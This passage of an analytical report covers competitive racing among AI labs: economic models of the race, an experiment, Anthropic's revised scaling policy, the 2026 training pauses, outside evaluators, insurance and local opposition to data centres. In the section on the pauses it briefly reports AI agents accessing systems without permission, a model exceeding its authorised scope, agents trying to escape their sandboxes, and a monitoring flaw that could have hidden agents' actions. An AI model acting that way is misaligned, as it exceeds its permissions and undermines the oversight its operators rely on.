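- π, the winner's prize as a share of everything the labs have at stake. If the prize is Π and each lab also has a business worth B, whoever wins, then π = Π / (Π + NB).

Suppose one of N equal labs considers waiting a month while the others carry on. Only its own research slows, so the hazard falls by V/N. It loses r because its income comes later, and κ(N − 1)π/N because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. It accepts the delay only if

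V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives the hurdle that V must reach:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A common rule makes every lab wait, so the hazard falls by the full V and no lab's chance of winning changes. The only cost is that income arrives later, so waiting is worthwhile if V ≥ r.

Gan's baseline has N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The racing hurdle is then

3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month,

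compared with 0.25 per cent under a common rule. If a month's delay would lower H by 0.02, the labs would jointly accept it, since the benefit is eight times the cost. But a racing lab would refuse, because the benefit is less than a quarter of what it requires.

Of the 8.3 per cent, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 7.5 from the contest for the prize, and 0.5 from the hazard externality, which is the danger one lab's speed creates for the others. When one lab waits, all three businesses become safer, but that lab counts only the benefit to its own.

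Gan sets the common rule to maximise the labs' combined payoff, so even that rule ignores harm to everyone else, which is much of the danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes an externality of this kind. As AI agents take on longer tasks, checking their work becomes too expensive, and companies profit from using unchecked agents while society bears much of the risk. An agreement among the labs might not help, since they could all gain from the practice.

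### Results for different numbers of labs

The table shows what labs do at each hurdle. In the no-contest case, each lab has the same chance of winning the prize whatever its speed.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share (% of compute) | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Three labs, no contest | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
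| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |

In Gan's model, four labs put everything except the fixed safety share into research. Gan assumes here that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share, so the extra danger comes entirely from stronger incentives to hurry. If each additional lab adds its own hazard, labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five labs.

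A common rule can help even if it lasts less than 69 months. If it can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the best rule lasts 30 months and carries a 47 per cent risk.

In this model, more safety work reduces the risk, but the labs offset part of the gain by speeding up. If all three labs must spend 25 per cent of their compute on safety instead of 5, they raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, the highest share then possible. The risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent, while a common rule on research with the same safety share would bring it to 4 per cent. Better safety research has a similar effect. If the labs learned a quarter more from each month of it, the risk would fall to 63 per cent at the old speed, but they would speed up and bring it back to 66. For the same reason, the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does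 not limit speed, would not slow the race in this model.

In the model, one lab slowing alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule does. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. The rivals slow because each is now more likely to win, so it gains less from further speed and has more to lose in a catastrophe. If the prize were smaller, rivals could respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up. A voluntary pledge by all three labs would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it.

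Gan finds one way to slow the race without limiting research. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, because each lab's research would advance all of them equally. The labs would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

### How much of this Gan assumes

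The 75 per cent risk and the 18-month takeoff period are inputs, not findings, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The racing speed is also an input, because Gan assumes that three racing labs would put half their compute into research and then chooses the κ that makes them do so. Nobody has measured κ. The chosen value means that a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5, which is plausible but could easily be wrong.

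The gap between 8.3 and 0.25 per cent therefore largely follows from the assumption that labs race at that speed. The calculation does show that discounting and the hazard externality could not explain such a speed by themselves, since together they give a hurdle of only 0.75 per cent.

The importance of the contest also depends on whether Gan removes it before or after the hazard externality. The risk is 75 per cent under racing and 6 per cent under the common rule, a gap of 69 points. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 per cent, which closes about 91 per cent of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to winning.

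Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 per cent of the gap. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent, and a racing lab's hurdle falls from 33 times that of the common rule to about 7 times. If the risk is below about 12 per cent, labs would do more research than Gan assumes even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for a catastrophe. These estimates should be lower than Gan's figure because they do not assume a full-speed takeoff, but a reader who accepts them has little reason to blame the contest for most of the danger.

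The labs in the model also cannot change course during the takeoff period, and income from customers does not affect their choices, whereas real labs do change course and depend heavily on that income.

### When restraint can last

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms respond to each other and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. At every moment, each of two firms chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their businesses. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

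Whether the firms race depends on λ, roughly the average rate of disaster they would face if they did. (The exact definition is the constant rate that would make racing worth the same to them.)

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint is impossible. The right-hand side is the growth in profit that both firms give up by keeping to the pace of safety research, and the danger is too small to justify it.
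- If λ is above (1 − g)α, the danger exceeds what a firm gives up by slowing down alone, so a firm would slow down even if its rival did not.
- In between, either outcome can last. Each firm keeps to the safe pace if it expects the other to, and races if it expects a race.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.9, both firms would be better off at the safe pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. They need a way to change what each expects of the other. Once expectations change, the threat of a race can keep both firms at the safe pace, because each knows the other would respond to cheating by racing.

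This is the main disagreement with Gan, who models a pledge as failing because nobody can punish a lab that breaks it. Which model fits better depends on how quickly labs can detect cheating and respond. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep a new AI model secret for some time before release. In the middle range of danger, restraint can then last only if the delay is short enough, because a long delay lets a cheating firm build a large lead before its rival notices.

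Secrecy thus makes restraint harder, while in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing less made teams safer. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams in that model choose only once and can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that interact every day can also use it to enforce an agreement.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Their formula for profit suits a state that values its lead over a rival as well as its own level of capability, because

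α × own − β × rival = (α − β) × own + β × (own − rival).

Suppose the weight on a state's own level, α − β, stays at 1 while the weight on its lead, β, rises from 1 to 3. With g = 0.5, the lower limit stays at 0.5 but the upper limit rises from 1 to 2. States that care more about being ahead can still keep to a safe pace together, but they can also stay trapped in a race at much higher levels of danger. They would also need to detect cheating sooner, because a secret lead would be worth more to them.

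*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose building AGI is equally likely to bring the winning firm a prize worth 50 or to cause a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. The winner expects 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −25. A firm that lets a rival win expects −50, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Every firm would rather nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to, each would rather be the winner. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, ways for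 firms to commit themselves and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances.

### An experiment with paired players

All these models assume that labs calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338. Their average age was 28.5, half were women, and 44 per cent were South African.

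Each participant ran an imaginary company and played against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Players could see each other's position and previous choice.

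Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in each round. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. These sums were small compared with the prize of 100 units, worth £2, for whoever had taken the most steps by the end. Players who tied split the prize.

The winner, or both players after a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. A player's chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The experiment therefore includes a contest, but not the possibility that one player's risk-taking endangers the other.

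The best outcome for a pair depended heavily on that maximum. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each if the maximum was 10 per cent, but only about 7 if it was 90 per cent. Even at 90 per cent, the temptation to cheat was strong, because a player who chose Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chose Safe would win outright and could expect about 99 units.

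Participants barely responded to the difference in risk. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

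When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was imitation. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 2.3 times as high as after a Safe choice. This is a correlation, since both players were reacting to everything that had happened so far.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into 57 per cent. The effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) in an analysis that adjusted for players' first choices, and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that did not. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

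Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less safe. People might have chosen Unsafe even when playing alone, because it paid more per round. The results do suggest that people copy a rival's risks, which fits the idea that expectations can keep a race going. But managers of an AI lab may behave differently, because they have far more than £2 at stake, as well as advisers, lawyers and months to decide.

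### From models to construction

These studies concern research and safety rather than construction. But Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much more a lab might pay than its landlord would to open a data centre on time, since only the lab falls behind its rivals if the opening is late.

Suppose a one-gigawatt site would hold a tenth of a lab's compute and opens a month late. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress, so losing a tenth for a month would set the lab back by about a day. With three labs, a month's delay costs each lab 2.75 per cent of its value before counting any gain in safety, or about $900 million a day for a lab worth $1 trillion. By the Carnegie formula, the late opening costs the site's owner about $480 million. The race would therefore roughly triple the amount worth paying to open on time. The lab might pay much less, though,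 because it could move chips from customers to research for a month. The estimate also assumes a value for κ, which nobody has measured.

A single company that held back on construction would probably achieve even less than one that held back in Gan's model, where each lab has its own compute. Actual labs compete for the same scarce chips and turbines. If one cancels an order, the manufacturer can sell the equipment to a rival, so the total amount of building may hardly change.

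A common rule on research might not slow construction either. Gan assumes that each lab's compute doubles every six months, however the lab uses it. Under the rule, the chips that labs don't use for research go to customers, and data centres go up as fast as before. After 69 months, each lab would have about 2,900 times its starting compute.

All that compute would make the rule easier to break. Suppose the labs paused research at the start of the takeoff period and kept adding compute for five years. By Gan's formula, a lab that then put half its compute into research could get through the whole period in about one month instead of 18 months. In the model, five years of safety research would have made this much less dangerous, but rivals would have very little time to notice and respond. A long pause in research may therefore need a limit on compute as well.

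Such a limit on building would be easier to monitor than a limit on research, because satellites can show a large data centre months before it opens. They cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. However, a limit on building would also hold back the computing that customers want.

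## What the pressure does to safety commitments

Frontier labs have set many of their own limits on what they train and release. For such limits to manage long-term risk, a lab has to set thresholds in advance for the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. It also has to test its models early enough to act on the results, and be able to stop training or hold back a finished model if the protection is not ready.

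Speed can weaken all three. A threshold is most useful if the lab chooses it before knowing what it will have to give up to comply. A lab in a hurry may reach the threshold before it has worked out what protection the model needs, which gives it a strong reason to rewrite the rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, says AI is at too early a stage and moving too fast for the company to specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

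Faster progress also leaves less time between a warning and the danger. Suppose a lab issues a warning when a model reaches a sixth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) at which it expects danger. The lab has about 15 months to prepare if effective compute doubles every six months, but less than eight if it doubles every three. Anthropic's early policy included a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped the fixed number in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support one. It also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent assessments had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly.

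The tests themselves may be falling behind the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Paying for chips during a pause

A lab's ability to stop depends partly on its contracts. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over the ten years from May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That minimum averages about $917 million a month, so if Anthropic left Amazon's machines idle for three months, it would still owe about $2.8 billion. Anthropic also expects to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month from December, though the agreement's $120.5 billion total is an upper limit.

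Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, and that about 80 per cent of this could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes that these figures come from an earlier, confidential draft of the company's prospectus. Spread evenly over the decade, the fixed part is about $114 million a day.

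If Anthropic paused, it would lose whatever the chips would otherwise have produced. The payments would not add to that loss, because Anthropic owes this money whether it pauses or not. But fixed payments prevent it from saving money by renting fewer chips during a pause, as a lab with flexible contracts could. The chips' owners cannot easily waive the rent, since many have borrowed against it.

A lab that pauses training may be able to put the chips to other uses. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. On the figures above, stopping all of that for 11 days would idle about $830 million of computing. However, Anthropic says customers want more than it can supply, and it earned almost $7 for every dollar it spent on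 serving them. Selling the idle capacity would therefore cover the rent even if it brought in only about a seventh as much per dollar. Finding the customers and adapting the machines could take longer than 11 days, and the lab would still fall behind in research.

The contracts become a much greater obstacle if the pause also affects customers. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that those customers can leave at any time. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. According to Mowshowitz, the company has about $131 billion on hand, which would cover those deals for about 15 months without any revenue. Anthropic could therefore afford a pause of several weeks, but a lab that needs new investors every year might not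 survive a long one.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

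The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 makes delay depend on rivals. It applies to "highly capable" models, such as one that could do two years of AI research at the 2018–2024 pace in a single year. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
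- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument themselves. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise applies when rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which is when a race is most dangerous. The first promise also limits the delay to the length of the lead. If Anthropic is four months ahead and needs six months to make a model safe, it can release the model after about four. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July, still included the appendix with these promises.

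Anthropic's explanation closely matches the claim that competition erodes commitments. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

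Some of the change may have other causes. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee argues in a personal capacity that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The old promise was therefore weaker than many people thought. Anthropic also says it found fixed lists of protections too rigid. A company that wants to keep earning money also has a reason to blame its rivals for a decision it would have liked to make anyway.

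Even so, competition is probably the main cause. The lists' rigidity is a good reason to replace them, but it does not explain why the duty to delay should depend on what other companies do. Anthropic changed the policy because it expected to have to choose between pausing and keeping up with careless rivals, though it says it had not yet faced that choice.

A conditional promise can still be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep to a safe pace if each expects the other to respond to cheating by racing. For Anthropic's second promise to work similarly, the company needs reliable information about its rivals' safety measures, but labs usually keep this information private.

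### The pauses of 2026

Labs paused in 2026 despite competition. The table lists the main cases. Several involve reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful actions.

| Company | What it stopped | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | On hold until 28 August |
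| Anthropic | Higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October; shelved by 28 September |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length of the September pause.

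Most of these decisions followed incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had accessed computer systems without permission. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about such activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and cut off internet access before resuming training.

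OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a lab can still restrain itself. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in testing. OpenAI gave up the launch while its rivals kept selling their own models. It may also have had commercial reasons, since few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

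Labs will therefore stop for a few weeks when something has visibly gone wrong. Stopping after an incident is easier than obeying a threshold set in advance, because customers and lawyers also want the company to stop. Some long-term dangers may give no such warning. The pauses were also short. Eleven days is about 2 per cent of the 18-month takeoff period in Gan's model.

Outsiders also had limited means of checking the repairs. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. But on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the reviewers said they had not verified the fixes.

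### Whether the pauses reached construction

None of these pauses had a visible effect on building. In July, before the first pause, the four hyperscalers expected to spend $720 billion to $745 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald. By late October, only the top of that range had changed, falling by $5 billion because of the late deliveries to Microsoft.

This comparison shows that a lab can stop training for a few weeks without slowing construction, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a longer pause. By the end of September, the four companies had already spent about 70 per cent of the year's budget, and they had ordered much of the rest long before. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their chips, so a pause would reduce a hyperscaler's spending only if the labs stopped paying or signed fewer contracts.

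Plans for 2027 are more informative because the companies had more time to change them. Amazon and Alphabet still planned large increases after the pauses, perhaps because they expected any further pauses to be brief or expected other customers to take the capacity. Anthropic signed or amended several agreements for SpaceX's chips between May and October, a period that included its own pause. A lasting slowdown would probably appear in new contracts like these before it appeared in construction budgets.

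### Pacing the frontier

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He proposed letting outside evaluators work inside the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to letting in outside evaluators. Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will not slow down alone, which is consistent with the February policy.

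In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a weaker commitment.

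President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its four requirements. Each company must monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee this work and make sure the company fixes any problems.

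The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). A company can therefore choose its own evaluator and the standard it is judged by. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

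The Accord mainly strengthens testing, one of the three parts of risk management. It sets no thresholds, and a company may keep training a model while it fixes a problem. It also does not limit speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

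Its defenders can reasonably say that agreeing on audits is a necessary first step. A lab that wants to slow down only if its rivals do needs evidence of what they are doing, and evaluators working in several labs could supply it. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law. But the evaluators' evidence would help such a lab only if they are free to share it.

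### A threshold that may have been crossed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, was an early test of outside evaluation. Anthropic gave the researchers unpublished data and let them interview its staff. They estimated that the abilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the extra speed to AI that helps with AI research.

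Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and which of its conclusions depended on the missing material, but readers cannot check its reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, competition between developers limits what evaluators can tell the public about the pace of AI development.

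The estimate matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a similar speed. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already. Whether it has depends on how one reads the policy. If overall speed counts, and progress in 2024 and 2025 was at least as fast as in 2018–2024, then METR's central estimate meets the threshold. If only AI's contribution counts, the estimate may fall short. For example, if AI accounted for 60 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress 1.6 times as fast.

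If Anthropic crosses the threshold, it plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, improve its security, test its models' behaviour more systematically, and have an outsider review its reports. It would have to delay only if one of the two conditions about competitors also held. Under the 2023 approach, the decision would have depended mainly on whether the protections were ready, but now it also depends on how far ahead Anthropic is and how careful its rivals are.

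McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of its speed and where it stands against the policy. If the company agrees that it has crossed the threshold, its response will test the February rewrite better than the pauses did, because the danger will have been measured before it caused an accident.

### What experts expect

Many specialists consider the race itself a serious danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. "Competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states release unsafe systems because they are racing, tied for first in average severity, at 3.49 out of 5.

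The experts put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe at 16.6 per cent if organisations and governments took no further precautions. With pragmatic precautions, they put only five other risks above 10 per cent. They therefore seem to think that realistic measures could reduce the danger from competitive dynamics substantially, though they still put every risk above 5 per cent with those measures in place.

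In the study, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than the four hyperscalers spend in a typical half-year. The survey results therefore do not mean that a sixth of experts expect the end of humanity. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of beliefs, not as measured frequencies. The experts answered before Anthropic rewrote its policy and before the pauses of 2026.

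The survey also found a mismatch of incentives. The experts thought that AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies were most responsible for reducing the risks, but that users and the general public were most vulnerable to them.

### Liability and insurance

One way to correct this mismatch is to make labs pay for the harm they cause. Ordinary liability works poorly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, a problem lawyers call judgment-proofness. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion a year, but the lab can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $20 billion. If a precaution costs $30 billion and halves the risk, it cuts the expected harm by $50 billion but the lab's expected loss by only $10 billion, so a lab that considers only its own costs will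 not take it.

Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers can act as private regulators by inspecting a company, charging it more if it is careless, making it bear part of any loss, or refusing to cover it. But insurance weakens a company's reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. It reduces harm only if the insurer's pressure outweighs this effect.

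Trout thinks insurance could make frontier AI safer, but only if the government designs the requirement carefully. He recommends requiring insurance only for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies tend to exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover the few major developers, so that insurers could not compete by charging too little or inspecting too lightly. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by the labs it insures, so that each lab would share the cost of the others' accidents and have a reason to want them to be careful. Trout would not let a lab rely on an insurer it owns alone. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research.

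The main practical difficulty is setting the price, because insurers usually base premiums on past losses and there is no record of AI catastrophes. Trout replies that insurers have had to price other rare disasters, such as nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks. Insurance cannot cover the worst outcomes, because after a catastrophe that killed most people, nobody would be left to pay or file claims.

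An insurer could also pay for careful testing much more easily than for a pause in research. Suppose a lab has $100 billion of cover, and extra testing lowers the chance of a full claim from 3 to 2 per cent. A fair premium would fall by $1 billion, far more than the $77 million in postponed revenue that a one-week release delay would cost the lab in the earlier example, which has $20 billion in yearly sales. But if the same reduction in risk required a lab worth $1 trillion to stop its research for a month, the delay would cost it about $27.5 billion by Gan's figures, which assume a value for a lead over rivals. The lab would refuse the discount and keep going unless its rivals had to stop too.

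## Whether the public consents

People who live beside a data centre may have to deal with its noise, exhaust and demand for water and power as soon as it opens, while the dangers that labs write safety rules for may never occur. In 2026, many of these residents had the chance to vote on a data centre.

Public legitimacy means that the people a project affects accept how others decided on it and how its costs and benefits fall. Three questions help to judge whether a data centre has it:

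1. Who decided, and could the people affected have changed the decision?
2. Who pays, and who benefits?
3. Can anyone enforce the builder's promises?

Legitimacy is different from popularity and legality. Few people want a landfill nearby, but they may accept one if an elected council chose the site openly, compensated the nearest households and can close it if it leaks. A town may welcome a data centre because of 500 promised jobs, then learn that the promise was not binding. A council can lawfully approve a site at a meeting that hardly anyone in town knew about.

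### A resident who uses AI and votes no

A nurse might use a chatbot every day and vote against a data centre two miles from her home. The chatbot will work just as well from another state, while the noise from a local site would reach only her and her neighbours. She is inconsistent only if she would refuse the site on any terms and still expects some other town to take it. She may want a better offer or a quieter design. But if every town waits for another to accept, none will get the computing its residents use.

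Her combination of views is common. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 60 per cent of heavy AI users opposed new data centres in their area, as did 64 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month. Yet only 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54 per cent of non-users. Researchers at Caltech, however, found more support for a local site among regular AI users, so use may soften opposition somewhat. In both studies, about 60 per cent or more of all respondents were opposed.

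An experiment at the University of Virginia helps to explain the nurse's vote. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned 809 American adults to judge one of four facilities within 10 miles of their home: a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. People liked the warehouse most, followed by the nuclear plant, the data centre and the landfill. They thought a data centre would benefit the country almost as much as a nuclear plant would, but it was the only facility from which they expected less benefit closer to home. About a third of the people who judged a warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, compared with 15 per cent of those who judged a data centre, and a fifth of these comments were sceptical.

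Maura Austin, the behavioural scientist behind the study, told a Virginia radio station that people may be directing their fears about AI at data centres (WVTF's *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (2026)). But in the Annenberg surveys, opposition to a local site rose from 49 to 61 per cent between the spring and July, while the share who expected AI to harm the country fell slightly, from 42 to 39 per cent. Distrust of AI may help to explain why opposition is so high, but it probably did not cause the rise, because distrust did not grow.

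### What pollsters asked

The table compares national polls from 2026. The first figures come from Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) covers the New York Times and Siena poll, and UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* covers CNBC's.

| Pollster | Dates | Respondents | Location asked about | Against (%) | For (%) |
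|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | Adults | Their area | 71 | 27 |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | Their area | 61 | 14 |
| New York Times and Siena | Early September | 1,503 likely voters | The United States | 61 | 34 |
| CNBC | 14–18 October | About 500 registered voters | Within 10 miles of home | 63 | 13 |

Annenberg's spring survey overlapped with Gallup's but found opposition 22 points lower, probably because about a quarter of its respondents chose a neutral answer. These figures therefore do not show that opposition fell after March. The difference in wording affected the results more than four months of hardening opinion did, so a trend is reliable only when the same pollster repeats the same question.

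Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 8,512 adults from 20 to 26 January and 10,548 from 20 July to 9 August, publishing the second survey in September. Between the two surveys, the share who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 to 54 per cent, according to *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026). The share who thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38 to 50 per cent, and for the quality of life nearby from 30 to 49 per cent. In the summer survey, 60 per cent said they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area.

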